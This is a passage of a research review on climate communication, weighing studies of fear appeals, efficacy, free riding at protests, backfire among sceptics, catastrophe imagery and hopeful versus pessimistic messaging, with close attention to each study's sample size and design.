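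In a review, *Why it is so hard to teach people* (2021), the same researchers argue that people don't arrive at these beliefs by reasoning from facts. The efficacy people report depends partly on how much their social circle expects of them and how they want to be seen. It also varies with how threatened and distressed they feel, which complicates Witte's treatment of threat and efficacy as separate judgements. On this view, a paragraph of explanation is the wrong way to change these beliefs, and pictures may work better.

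There is evidence that convincing people an action has more impact is not always the best way to get them to do it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Those that stressed the environmental impact of particular actions reliably made people think the actions had more impact, but the interventions that got people thinking about the future did most to motivate them, both to change their own habits and to donate or volunteer.

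The two findings may also concern different beliefs. Many people think that recycling does more good than flying less, and that mistake is fairly easy to correct. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* asked people to rank 21 behaviours by the emissions they save. Many put them in the wrong order, and the interventions led people to commit to more effective ones. It is harder to convince someone that any of the 21 will affect the climate, because one person's emissions are a tiny share of the world's.

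### Rewriting a real warning

Markowitz, Slovic and Slovic (2025), in *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis*, tested whether a real catastrophic message would work better if its language conveyed more efficacy. They took the conclusion of the *2024 State of the Climate Report*, subtitled *Perilous Times on Planet Earth*, in which 14 scientists and communicators warn of "climate catastrophe". They asked the chatbot Claude to make the text raise readers' self-efficacy while changing as few words as possible, then checked and adjusted the result. In the original, the future of humanity "hangs in the balance". The new version says that it "rests in our capable hands" and that "we have the knowledge and capabilities" to prevent the catastrophe.

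The first study recruited 403 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, which was nearly twice as many people as the researchers' preregistered calculation required. Each person read one of the two versions and then rated their climate attitudes, intentions to act and sense of control on seven-point scales. Among Democrats, the efficacy version raised intentions (p = 0.026, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions had the same effect) and sense of control (p = 0.040). If equal numbers of Democrats read each version, both gains come to a d of roughly 0.3. Republicans showed no significant change. The researchers also asked participants how much of their $5 payment they would donate and whether they would pay more for petrol, groceries and other goods. The only difference was that readers of the efficacy version were more willing to pay a fee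 on airline tickets.

The second study had 702 people and added two groups, one that read a version in the style of a newspaper article and one that read nothing. The groups did not differ significantly on the main scales. The clearest difference was that, in both parties, people who read the newspaper version felt more in control than people who read nothing. Neither the newspaper version nor the efficacy version changed people's willingness to donate, to pay more or to vote for politicians committed to climate action.

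Markowitz and colleagues suspect that Americans have heard so much about climate change, and hold such settled political views on it, that rewording a report makes little difference. They didn't measure how settled those views were, and they acknowledge that their rewrite may have been too mild. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 175 people per group, a true effect of d = 0.2 would produce a significant result less than half the time.

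The comparison is also narrower than it looks, because the original text already says that decisive action can avert "profound human suffering", so both groups read a catastrophic message that offered a solution. And although the researchers wanted to raise self-efficacy, the new wording is mostly about what "we" can do. Their sample question on control is also about collective action. Readers rate whether climate change would do less harm "if everyone took action", and they can fully agree while seeing no point in acting themselves.

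### Would people leave it to others?

Strong faith in the group could even keep people from taking part. A sympathiser who expects a march to succeed anyway can skip it and still benefit, which economists call free riding.

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, tested the idea at the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. They began surveying adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne two weeks beforehand, and 1,510 people completed all three surveys. They asked people whether they planned to go and how many other respondents they thought would go. Then they told a randomly chosen two-thirds what share of respondents in their city were planning or leaning towards going, which ranged from 33% to 37%. People who had guessed too low raised their estimate of turnout by about 4 percentage points, and people who had guessed too high lowered it by 5 to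 6.

In a December survey, 11% of respondents said they had taken part in their city's rally. For each extra percentage point of turnout that people expected, their own chance of going fell by about two-thirds of a point. By that estimate, someone whose forecast rose by 4 points became nearly 3 points less likely to go, a large drop when only 11% went.

Without the experiment, the data would have led to the opposite conclusion. People who expected a big turnout were slightly more likely to go, probably because enthusiasts both attend and expect others to. The surveys behind the social identity model could be misleading in the same way. But the model's experiments also found that efficacy increases collective action, so free riding can't be the only explanation.

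The German result also has weaknesses. The study relied on people's memory of what they had done nearly three months earlier, and its calculation assumes that the information affected attendance only by changing how many others people expected to attend. The study also changed expectations about turnout, which are not the same as confidence that the movement could win.

Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite a similar experiment during Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement that also found free riding. They also cite a study of Chilean school students in 2011 that found the reverse, with pupils more likely to skip school for a national protest when others in their network did. One theory they discuss is that people free-ride when a movement has modest goals but wait for safety in numbers when it aims to overthrow the existing order.

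If a campaigner says that thousands are already coming, some supporters may decide that she can manage without them. She can avoid this by saying that the campaign can win but still needs more people, which preserves collective efficacy and gives listeners a reason to think they are needed. The German experiment tested only news of how many others planned to come, so we can't tell from it whether the second appeal would have raised turnout.

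## Do dire warnings make people doubt climate change?

Dire warnings would be a bigger problem for campaigners if they made people doubt climate change than if they only led people to skip a march they expected to succeed without them. Reviews of fear appeals found little sign of backfire, but most of their evidence came from health, and smokers rarely respond to a warning by denying that cancer exists. People warned about climate change can escape the fear by rejecting the danger itself, as many others already do.

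Suppose three people read an article about children who will die in the heatwaves of 2080. The first believes that people generally get what they deserve. The children did nothing to cause the warming, and she finds it easier to doubt the warming than to accept that the world could be so unfair to them. The second feels the article is telling him what to think and how to live, and he resists its message because he resents the pressure, a response called reactance. The third thinks the writer is trying to manipulate her feelings, so she stops trusting the article.

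A writer can't win all three back in the same way. Ending the article with solutions might reassure someone who believes in a fair world, but a list of things to do could annoy someone who already feels pushed. Someone who resents the article may also go on believing in climate change but refuse to do what it asks. Several experiments cited as evidence of backfire measured only what readers intended to do, not whether they doubted climate change.

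### Belief in a just world

In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) tried to explain why belief in global warming had stagnated or fallen in the United States while the evidence for it grew. They suggested that dire information threatens people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by denying or discounting global warming.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* summarizes two experiments that tested the idea. In the first, 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world, which included the item "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice." They then read a news article that opened with facts from the Intergovernmental Panel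 on Climate Change. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions. Students who read about solutions became less sceptical and had more faith that science could solve the problem. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world.

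The two endings differed in how frightening they were and in whether they offered a solution, so the students may have reacted to the missing solution rather than to the catastrophe. Feinberg and Willer have since described the result in much the same way, as a contrast between dire messages that present the problem as solvable and those that don't.

Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes Feinberg and Willer's second experiment, in which 45 volunteers recruited online unscrambled jumbled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", to temporarily strengthen their belief in a just world, and half got sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone then watched two videos by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity. In one, a train speeds towards a small girl. In the other, anxious children imitate a ticking clock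 as they describe the devastation to come. Afterwards, those given the hopeful sentences were 29% more sceptical about climate change than the others and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

This experiment varied people's belief in justice and kept the videos the same, so it can show who reacts badly to a frightening video, but not whether a milder one would have done better. The 29% is also hard to interpret because the gap it represents depends on the lower average. On a scale from one to six, 29% above 2.0 is a gap of 0.58 points, and 29% above 3.0 is a gap of 0.87 points.

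Both samples were very small. A study with 22 or 23 people in each group has about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect of 0.29, the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. Its result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is about 0.6 or more, so a significant finding will probably exaggerate an effect of ordinary size. The Berkeley experiment had about 48 readers for each ending, and fewer in each group once the researchers separated strong believers in a just world from weak ones.

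Feinberg and Willer later called their own studies underpowered, meaning too small to detect realistic effects reliably, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). They proposed several replications with 6,860 people in total, nearly fifty times the original 142. The paper's summary gives no results, so it neither confirms nor refutes the finding. Readers should not treat the effect as established when the researchers who reported it think it needs retesting on that scale.

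*Climate Change Doom Communication From a Fear Appeal Perspective* (De Graaf, Bal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more threatening climate messages make people more sceptical, though not by repeating the Berkeley study. Its two experiments, with 154 and 368 people, compared high-threat messages with low-threat ones. The high-threat messages did not increase scepticism, reactance or avoidance, but they did not increase motivation, intentions or acceptance of climate policies either.

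If half of the 368 people saw each version, the larger experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1. It could also have missed an effect that occurred only among people who strongly believe the world is just. Willer and colleagues now claim only that effect for the original study.

### Resistance to pressure

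*How to talk about climate change* (Chan, 2022) describes an experiment that Chan ran with Jack Lin on 762 Americans. Everyone read a passage about the effects of climate change, but half read a version with added words such as "serious" and "grave". Participants then said how likely they were to do things such as eat locally grown food, take public transport and use less water. The added words made people less willing to do these things, especially Republicans.

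Chan attributes this response to reactance. Republicans tend to score higher on a measure of how much people dislike restrictions on their freedom, and he reports that these scores accounted for their response. He argues that they saw the word "serious" as an attempt to control their opinion and asserted their independence by, for example, saying they would use even more water.

The explanation is less certain than the result because Chan and Lin randomly assigned the adjectives but not people's dislike of restrictions. People who dislike restrictions more may also trust climate scientists less, which could produce the same pattern. The experiment also compared an emphatic passage with a plain one, so it doesn't show that the emphatic passage did worse than saying nothing. And because it measured intentions, it can't show that anyone came to doubt climate change.

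The adjectives told readers how to judge the harm but described no more of it, so this tested emphatic wording more than predictions of catastrophe. Chan says that people respond better to what they stand to lose than to what they stand to gain, and he does not advise writers to play down the harm. By his reasoning, a writer can report that the sea will flood a town but should let readers decide how serious that is.

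*The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks, 2024) reports an online experiment that varied how threatening an appeal was and whether it called on individuals to change or called for a change of policy. The more threatening appeals frightened people more. But it was the appeals to individuals that made people feel their freedom was under threat and raised reactance, and this did not depend significantly on how threatening the appeal was. Along with De Graaf's results, this suggests that people resist being told what to do more than being scared. If so, a frightening message that asks readers to support a carbon tax may meet less resistance than a mild one that asks them to stop flying.

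Some readers also resist climate policy. For his dissertation, *Threatening Messages in Climate Change Communication*, Scharks (2016) showed Americans climate advertisements that used fear appeals. Right-leaning viewers responded with anger and counterarguments, which he used to measure reactance. Those who reacted this way lowered their support for climate policy more than right-leaning viewers of a control advertisement. They were also less inclined to donate money, even to conservative causes.

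The comparison on policy is not fully random, because viewers were grouped by whether the advertisement made them angry. An advertisement about climate change probably angers people who already dislike climate policy more than it angers others, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect their earlier views.

Another of Scharks's experiments fits less well with the standard advice to add efficacy to a frightening message. Some of his advertisements appealed to collective efficacy by saying that everyone could work together to solve the problem. These lowered support for climate policy among right-leaning people, perhaps because "working together" sounded to them like government regulation. Left-leaning people responded instead to the location shown, supporting climate policy more after seeing a picture of an American city under threat than after seeing one of a city in the Philippines.

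### Headlines that look manipulative

Readers can also distrust a headline that asks nothing of them if they think its author is trying to manipulate their emotions. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, studied this suspicion in 521 British adults. Inoculation means warning people about a manipulative technique and showing them weak examples of it, so that they recognize it later.

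The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to watch an inoculation video. It warned them about emotional manipulation in headlines, such as using a sad child to lure people into watching a video. It then showed how a writer might replace "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse" and how that might leave readers feeling hopeless. The control group watched a video about drawing.

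Everyone then scrolled through a simulated social media feed of four doom headlines about climate, four standard climate headlines and four unrelated headlines. They could like, dislike, share, comment on or flag each one. Finally, they rated how manipulative the eight climate headlines were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very), and said how often they intended to take nine actions that cut their own emissions.

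| Headlines | Readers | Rating after drawing video | Rating after inoculation video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| Standard | Left-leaning | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| Standard | Right-leaning | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Doom | All | 4.40 | 5.34 |
| Doom | Left-leaning | 3.99 | 5.18 |
| Doom | Right-leaning | 4.75 | 5.71 |

In the control group, people rated doom headlines 1.09 points more manipulative than standard ones. Among those who had watched the inoculation video, the gap was 2.01 points. O'Boyle and colleagues call this gap discernment, and the video increased it (d = 0.68). The increase came from harsher ratings of doom headlines, since ratings of standard headlines barely changed. Inoculated participants also disliked and flagged doom headlines more often and shared them less.

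But the video had just taught viewers that this sort of wording is manipulative, so their average rating of 5.34 for doom headlines partly reflects that lesson. The control group's 4.40 is a better guide to what people think without coaching, and it is only slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4.

In the control group, right-leaning people found standard climate headlines about as manipulative (4.00) as left-leaning people found doom headlines (3.99). The study had only 101 right-leaning participants, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that replacing doom headlines with standard ones would not eliminate right-leaning readers' suspicion.

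O'Boyle and colleagues also found that people who saw doom headlines as more manipulative had weaker intentions to cut their emissions. Each extra point on the seven-point manipulation scale was associated with intentions that were, on average, 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers think doom messages may undermine people's intentions and advise campaigners to reconsider using them.

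The correlation between finding doom headlines manipulative and having weaker intentions to cut emissions doesn't show that the headlines weakened anyone's intentions. Every participant saw the same doom headlines, so there was no comparison group that hadn't seen them. Right-leaning participants found climate headlines more manipulative in general, and if they also cared less about cutting emissions, that alone would produce the correlation. People who don't plan to drive less may also find it convenient to call the headlines manipulative.

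The randomized part of the experiment is a better test, and its result points the other way. The inoculation video raised ratings of how manipulative doom headlines seemed by 0.94 points. If each point lowered intentions by 0.13, inoculated people should have scored about 0.12 lower than the control group, but they scored slightly higher, at 3.32 against 3.28. Either seeing a headline as manipulative doesn't weaken people's intentions, or the video strengthened them in some other way that offset the loss.

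The study also did not measure whether participants had come to doubt climate change. Readers can think a journalist is exaggerating and still accept that the planet is warming, though distrust of a headline could turn into distrust of the science. O'Boyle and colleagues cite earlier work in which the phrase "climate emergency" made news seem less credible.

### Sceptical and right-leaning readers

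The evidence that dire warnings make the average reader doubt climate change is weak. The direct evidence comes from 142 people, and the effect did not appear in De Graaf's larger samples. It is more plausible among people who already question the science, though most of the evidence about them concerns resistance and policy support, not belief.

Researchers have often studied this resistance with a gentler message, that climate scientists agree humans are warming the planet. *Psychological Reactance From Reading Basic Facts on Climate Change* (2019) reports that this message provoked reactance only among Republicans who question whether climate change exists. "Right-leaning" may therefore be too broad a term for the readers campaigners risk antagonizing, since Republicans who accept the science have less to resist.

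People can react against a message without changing their minds. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, found no evidence in their meta-analysis that messages about the scientific consensus backfire. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, an experiment with 10,527 people, these messages slightly strengthened belief in climate change (d between 0.06 and 0.10). They worked better on right-leaning people and on those with little trust in climate scientists, who tended to know less about the consensus beforehand. Adding that scientists agree climate change is a crisis didn't make the messages more effective, but it didn't polarize the audience either.

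Those messages inform people more than they frighten them, so they can't show how sceptics respond to a dire warning. The 63-country experiment included one, and Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that it lowered support for climate policy among sceptics. If sceptics are a small minority of the audience, that drop would barely change the overall average.

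How much this loss matters depends on the campaign's audience. Keith Gaby, who was the communications director for climate at the Environmental Defense Fund, defended its videos to Kaplan by saying that strong messages help in "activating people who are already with you". He said he would consider Feinberg and Willer's findings if he were running a large campaign to change sceptics' minds. Annoying some sceptics to make supporters more active makes sense only if frightening messages do have that effect on supporters. De Graaf and colleagues looked for both gains in motivation and harm, and found neither.

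## Do pictures of catastrophe make people turn away?

Most of those experiments tested words, but climate campaigns also depend on photographs. A photograph of a flooded town can alarm people as much as a paragraph about it, but it can't name a cause or recommend a remedy. O'Neill (2017), in *Engaging with Climate Change Imagery*, gives the example of a report that scientists predict more hot weather. To convey this without words, a designer would need to show a scientist at work, a rising graph and a blazing sun, and some viewers might still conclude that scientists were trying to alter the sun.

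A picture of a disaster conveys a threat but doesn't show viewers what they can do about it. In Witte's model, viewers who don't already believe they can do something effective control their fear by avoiding the subject.

### "Fear won't do it"

O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) summed up that expectation in their title, *Fear Won't Do It*, and more than 1,200 later works cite the paper. They combined two British studies, one of images and one of icons, meaning things that viewers care about and that climate change will damage. They concluded that frightening pictures attract attention but that fear is "generally an ineffective tool for motivating genuine personal engagement". O'Neill uses "engagement" to mean what people think, feel and do about climate change, which is more than attention.

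Both researchers were building on their own earlier work. For the exploratory study *Representing climate change futures*, Nicholson-Cole had interviewed 30 people about how they pictured climate change. In her doctoral thesis, *An iconic approach to representing climate change*, O'Neill (2008) had compared icons chosen by the public with icons chosen by scientists. The public's icons, drawn from focus groups and an online survey, were the Norfolk Broads (a wetland in eastern England), London and the polar bear. The scientists' icons, drawn from a scientific conference, were the West Antarctic ice sheet, ocean acidification and the shutdown of a major system of ocean currents.

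Workshop participants filled in questionnaires before and after reading an information sheet on each icon. The scientists' icons mostly left them feeling helpless or bored, and seemed too technical to them. The public's icons interested and moved them more. They rated one of these, the polar bear, the least relevant of the six icons, but a substantial number felt strongly attached to it, while others dismissed it as a cliché.

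The scientists' icons were also more remote and harder to understand, so the workshop can't show that fear put people off. People are also unlikely to be bored by something that is too frightening. London was among the icons that engaged people, and O'Neill had modelled how floods would threaten it. Her results are better evidence for showing people places they know than for avoiding fear.

### Sorting pictures by importance and power

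*On the Use of Imagery for Climate Change Engagement* (O'Neill, Boykoff and colleagues, 2013) compared a much wider range of pictures, taken from newspapers in Australia, Britain and the United States. In workshops in Melbourne, Norwich and Boulder, Colorado, participants each sorted the same pictures twice, once by how important each picture made climate change feel and once by how able it made them feel to do something about it.

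The technique is called Q-method. O'Neill prints the pictures as laminated postcards and the sorting grid on a large sheet of paper. A typical grid has a fixed number of spaces in each column, many in the middle and few at the ends, so participants have to decide which pictures provoke the strongest reactions. Researchers then look for people who arranged the pictures similarly.

| Picture | Made climate change feel important? | Made people feel able to act? |
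|---|---|---|
| Flood from the air, melting ice sheet, drought-cracked ground | Yes | No, it undermined the feeling |
| Deforestation, coral reef | Yes | No, it undermined the feeling |
| Polar bear | Fairly | No |
| Temperature graph | Somewhat | No effect |
| Politicians | No | No, especially in Australia |
| Celebrities and business leaders | No | No |
| Solar panels, wind farm, electric car | Little effect | Yes |
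| Home insulation | Little effect | Yes, especially in the United States |
| Traffic jam | Little effect | Yes, especially in Britain and Australia |

The table suggests a trade-off between the sense of importance, which researchers call salience, and a sense of power. O'Neill concludes that few pictures, if any, increase both. O'Neill's advice on which to aim for depends on the audience. A flood may suit people who have never thought much about climate change, and a wind farm may suit people who already care.

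O'Neill and colleagues use the term self-efficacy loosely for this sense of power. A picture recommends no particular action, so someone who feels able to "do something" may be thinking about what she can do, whether it would work, or both. The traffic jam also shows a problem, not a solution. It may have made people feel capable because they could imagine leaving the car at home. If so, a picture needs to show viewers their own part more than it needs to be cheerful.

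Pictures of politicians did badly on both counts, and newspapers print them often. O'Neill's study of newspaper coverage in 2011 found a politician in 28% of the images. Pictures of climate impacts made up 23% in Britain, 16% in the United States and 7% in Australia. If photographs were putting newspaper readers off climate change, pictures of politicians were at least as likely to be responsible as pictures of climate impacts.

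Julia Metag and colleagues repeated the exercise with 75 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. IKMZ, the University of Zurich's communication research department, reports much the same pattern, with disasters linked to salience, and renewable energy and transport to a sense of power. Because the results agree across six countries, the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one workshop. But all six are rich Western countries, and Metag's team used the same method, so any bias in it would affect both sets of results.

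### Does the trade-off survive an experiment?

One such bias comes from the grid. Suppose no picture changes how capable a participant feels. She still has to put some of them at the bottom of the grid, and she might put the flood there because solar panels remind her of something she could buy. Her grid then ranks the flood below the solar panels for making her feel capable, but it doesn't show that the flood made her feel less capable than she did before seeing it, which is what "undermined" implies.

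The samples were also small, and people willing to spend time sorting climate pictures probably care about the subject more than most. Q-method is good at finding shared views of an issue, but it doesn't measure how common each view is among the public.

Hart and Feldman (2016), whose experiment O'Neill describes in her review, avoided both problems. They showed a large panel of Americans mocked-up news stories with different pictures. A picture of large-scale flooding did not make people feel less capable or more convinced that climate change mattered. Pictures of smokestacks and a protest march had no effect on either feeling. A picture of solar panels made people feel more capable, but the story beside it discussed ways to address climate change, which may explain part of the increase.

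O'Neill suggests that the difference in method may explain the conflict with her own results. That seems right, but Hart and Feldman's experiment is a better guide to the effect of a newspaper photograph. Its participants, like newspaper readers, saw one picture beside an article and had no others to rank it against. The sorting studies show which differences people notice when they compare pictures side by side, and those differences may be too small to matter when people see only one.

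Method also affects the results in other ways. *Climate Visuals* (Corner, Webster and Teriete, 2015), a guide for campaigners, summarizes research that included four discussion groups and a survey in three countries. A picture of a polar bear drew positive responses in the survey, but cynicism and weariness in the groups. The groups also mocked a photograph of a family happily insulating their home, although home insulation had done very well in the sorting workshops. People in a group may talk each other into cynicism, while survey respondents may not think about a picture long enough to tire of it.

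Some claims about frightening pictures rest on researchers' interpretations of the images rather than on viewers' reactions. Nerlich and Jaspal (2014), also in O'Neill's review, analysed the photographs that illustrated news about a UN report on extreme weather. They argued that empty, parched landscapes convey powerlessness and that satellite views of hurricanes provoke helplessness and overwhelming fear. Their readings are plausible, but another viewer might feel awe at the same hurricane, or want to check the forecast.

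### Discomfort and disengagement

People can feel bad about a picture without turning away from it. *Climate visuals* (Chapman and colleagues, 2016), a journal article on the research behind the campaigners' guide, reports on a study that measured both feelings and intentions. Pictures of solutions made people feel better and divided them less than other pictures did, but pictures of climate impacts produced stronger intentions to change personal behaviour. A campaigner who wanted to strengthen those intentions would have picked the wrong photographs by choosing the ones that made people feel better, although people often don't act on their stated intentions.

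Dramatic images can also make people worry more about a danger while thinking it less likely. Lowe and colleagues (2006) questioned people who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film in which a new ice age arrives abruptly. Viewers became more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events, perhaps because the film made such events look like something that happens only in films. It's hard to say whether that counts as disengagement, since their concern grew.

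To find out whether people turn away, researchers would have to record whether they look away, scroll past, skip the next climate story or leave a mailing list. They would have to do this over time, because people may be able to bear a picture once but not every week. O'Neill's and Metag's teams instead asked people how a set of pictures made them feel, which doesn't show what those people did the next time they saw a flood in the news.

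Newer research has done little to fill this gap. *Visualizing climate change in the media* (Bravo, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 124 publications from 2005 to 2024, more than half of them from the last five years. Of the 178 uses of a research method it recorded, only three were experiments, two were image sorts and one was eye-tracking, which can show directly where people look. By far the most common method was manual content analysis, in which researchers classify what pictures show.

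Their review may have missed some experiments because they included only studies of traditional or digital media and searched for "media" or "news" in the title, keywords or abstract. A psychologist who showed people photographs in a laboratory might not have used either word. The imbalance is still striking, particularly as research on social media grows. Researchers can classify wildfire pictures on Instagram to learn what people post, and likes and comments show who responded. But these data don't record someone who found a picture unbearable and put down her phone.

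*Visualizing Climate Change* (2025) used climate visuals to test whether perceptions of threat and efficacy affect people differently depending on whether they are thinking in abstract or concrete terms. If they do, the same picture of a flood could move one viewer and leave another indifferent. O'Boyle's simulated social media feed recorded what users did, which is closer to what image researchers need, but it tested the wording of headlines, not pictures.

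The evidence therefore suggests that pictures of catastrophe make people uncomfortable and, in workshops, make them feel less able to affect climate change. Few researchers have tested whether such pictures also make people stop paying attention or stop acting, so the evidence doesn't settle that question.

### What campaigners were told

The best-known guidance comes from Climate Visuals, a project of the British charity Climate Outreach. The research behind its seven principles included discussions with 32 people in London and Berlin, according to PreventionWeb's *Climate visuals*, and an online survey of 3,014 people in Britain, Germany and the United States, according to SCNAT's *Climate Visuals*. This was a much broader sample than the sorting workshops had.

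Corner and colleagues found that pictures of climate impacts were emotionally powerful but could overwhelm people, so they recommended that campaigners show serious impacts close to home rather than avoid pictures of disasters. They preferred photographs of real people coping with those impacts to staged ones, and found that people reacted more strongly to pictures of one or two people, especially people looking into the camera, than to pictures of crowds. They also reported that people on the political right had flatter emotional responses to distant impacts, while pictures of solutions produced mostly positive emotions on both the left and the right.

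Pictures of local extreme weather made climate change feel more immediate and worrying, but their drawback was that people also thought Western countries could cope and recover. A photograph of a flood in their own country might therefore make viewers feel less helpless partly because they are less alarmed about the outcome.

Climate Visuals made stronger claims when it described the principles to the public. *Climate Visuals 7 Core Principles for Climate Change Communication OCM datasheet* (ICCROM, 2023) reproduces its statement that its evidence and experience "proves that imagery needs to embody people-centred narratives and positive solutions", and that campaigners can promote positive action only if it does. Discussions and a survey can show which pictures people like, trust or find moving, but they can't prove that a type of picture is necessary for action. Chapman's result on intentions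 is also evidence against this claim, since pictures of impacts did more than pictures of solutions to make people intend to change.

Climate Visuals has been more cautious elsewhere than in its claim of proof. It acknowledges "substantial disparity and gaps in knowledge" in research on photography. After testing pictures in Germany, it found many of its principles reflected in people's responses, but called for more research on how images affect people's awareness of climate risks and their self-efficacy.

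## Does hope move people more than fear?

Climate Visuals told campaigners that pictures must show positive solutions, drawing on a wider belief that hope moves people more than fear does. In *Hope, Fear and the Extinction Rebellion*, a guest post for the charity that runs Climate Visuals, Ettinger (2019) described how Extinction Rebellion took the opposite view. The campaign had filled its website with skulls and hourglasses and wrote mostly about the impacts of climate change, not the solutions.

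Surveys have linked both fear and hope to support for climate policy. Rode and Ditto (2021) review studies in which people with strong negative feelings about global warming support climate policy more, and others in which hopeful people support it more and campaign for it more actively. Both can be true because many people are frightened and hopeful at once. Mackay, Klas and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, asked 299 Australians about both feelings. Most of the participants accepted that humans cause climate change. Of the 299, 288 expressed fear and 266 expressed hope, so most felt both. Sometimes the two had the same source. People feared that governments and companies would do nothing, and took hope from signs that attitudes were changing.

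### Two kinds of hope

Someone can be hopeful because she thinks people will solve a problem, or because she thinks there isn't much of a problem. *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*, from the North American Association for Environmental Education, summarizes a 2012 study in which the Swedish researcher Maria Ojala set out to distinguish these two kinds of hope. She gave questionnaires to 723 teenagers living with their parents and 381 young adults who had left home.

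Ojala calls hope constructive if it accompanies taking the problem seriously. Her questionnaire covered three sources of this kind of hope. Some young people saw their worries in a more positive light, for instance by noting that more people now knew about climate change. Others trusted technology or environmental organizations, and others believed that ordinary people's actions could make a difference. She separately measured hope that comes from denying that climate change is serious, which is one form of false hope.

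In both groups, young people with more constructive hope did more to save energy at home, even after Ojala allowed for their values, knowledge, gender and social influences. Those whose hope rested on denial did less, but after the same adjustments this link was statistically significant only among the teenagers. She did not study protest or other political action.

In two American surveys in 2013, researchers from a long-running project at Yale and George Mason universities asked about politics. In April, they asked people who accepted that global warming was happening what, if anything, made them hopeful or doubtful that it could be reduced. The most common answer about hope was that nothing made them hopeful (17% of those who replied), followed by other people's efforts (16%) and growing awareness (15%). A smaller group trusted God or nature to take care of it. When people explained their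 doubts, they mostly cited human failings, such as not caring enough (25%) and greed (18%).

The researchers turned these answers into statements and asked a new sample in December how far they agreed. They analysed 1,310 people, leaving out anyone who was very sure that global warming was not happening. The statements fell into four groups. The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower someone scores on each outcome if she scores one standard deviation higher on one group and average on the other three.

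| Belief | A statement of this kind | Policy support | Political intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| False hope | No need to worry, nature will take care of it | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late to do anything | −0.25 | −0.29 |

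Political intentions meant how likely people were to take actions such as signing a petition or writing to an official if someone they liked and respected asked them to. That is an easier test than whether they would do so unasked.

People who thought that others were unwilling to act were slightly more willing to act themselves, and their hope was more strongly linked to their political intentions. Among people with a lot of constructive doubt (one standard deviation above average), each standard deviation of constructive hope went with political intentions about 0.27 standard deviations higher. Among people with little such doubt, the figure was about 0.03. This pattern did not appear for policy support. A person who thinks we can solve the problem but are currently failing to has a reason to join in. Someone who is sure that humanity will manage can leave the work to others, which resembles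 the free riding in the German strike experiment.

The negative results for false hope are less informative than they look. All the false-hope statements the researchers quote begin with the claim that we don't need to worry about climate change. Someone who agrees with that will see little point in regulating carbon dioxide, so part of the correlation comes from how the statements are worded. The results for fatalistic doubt have the same problem.

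The line between the two kinds of hope also depends on wording. Ojala counted trust in technology as constructive hope. The American researchers counted the belief that science and technology will solve climate change as false hope, because their statement added that there was therefore no need to worry. An engineer who develops batteries might agree with Ojala's version and reject the American one. A campaigner who praises batteries can't be sure which belief her readers will take away.

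### Good news and complacency

Campaigners who want to give people hope often report progress, such as the news that 2014 was the first year in four decades in which global carbon emissions did not grow. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether such news motivates people to do more.

Hornsey and Fielding first asked 574 people about their feelings. Negative emotions were strongly related to people's motivation to cut emissions and to their sense of efficacy, while hope and similar emotions were much more weakly related to both. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 431 people each received an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about how fast the world was reducing its emissions.

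An optimistic message could raise people's sense of efficacy, because emissions that have stopped growing are evidence that efforts work, but it could also make climate change seem less threatening. In Hornsey and Fielding's study, people who read the optimistic message had no higher sense of efficacy than those who read the pessimistic one, but they thought climate change was less of a risk to them and felt less distressed about it. As a result, they were less motivated to cut emissions.

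According to the paper's subtitle, focusing on progress "weakens mitigation motivation", which suggests that the optimistic message left people less motivated than if they had read nothing. But the paper emphasizes the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic messages, which could also arise if the pessimistic message motivated people and the optimistic one had no effect. This distinction doesn't matter to a campaigner choosing between the two messages, but it does matter to one who wonders whether good news does harm.

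Hornsey and Fielding's result also concerns only one kind of good news, a report that emissions have stopped growing. Such a report describes what others have already achieved and gives readers nothing to do. It comes close to inviting false hope, since it is easy to conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem. News that residents stopped a coal plant by turning up at hearings would be hopeful too, but it would show readers how people like them had won. The experiment doesn't show whether that kind of news would make readers complacent.

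### Head to head

In another experiment, MacKinnon, Davis and Arnocky gave 140 North American adults invented news articles that were either optimistic or pessimistic about the environment (*Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*). They observed how people behaved instead of relying only on what people remembered or intended. The optimistic articles made people more optimistic and led them to do more for the environment.

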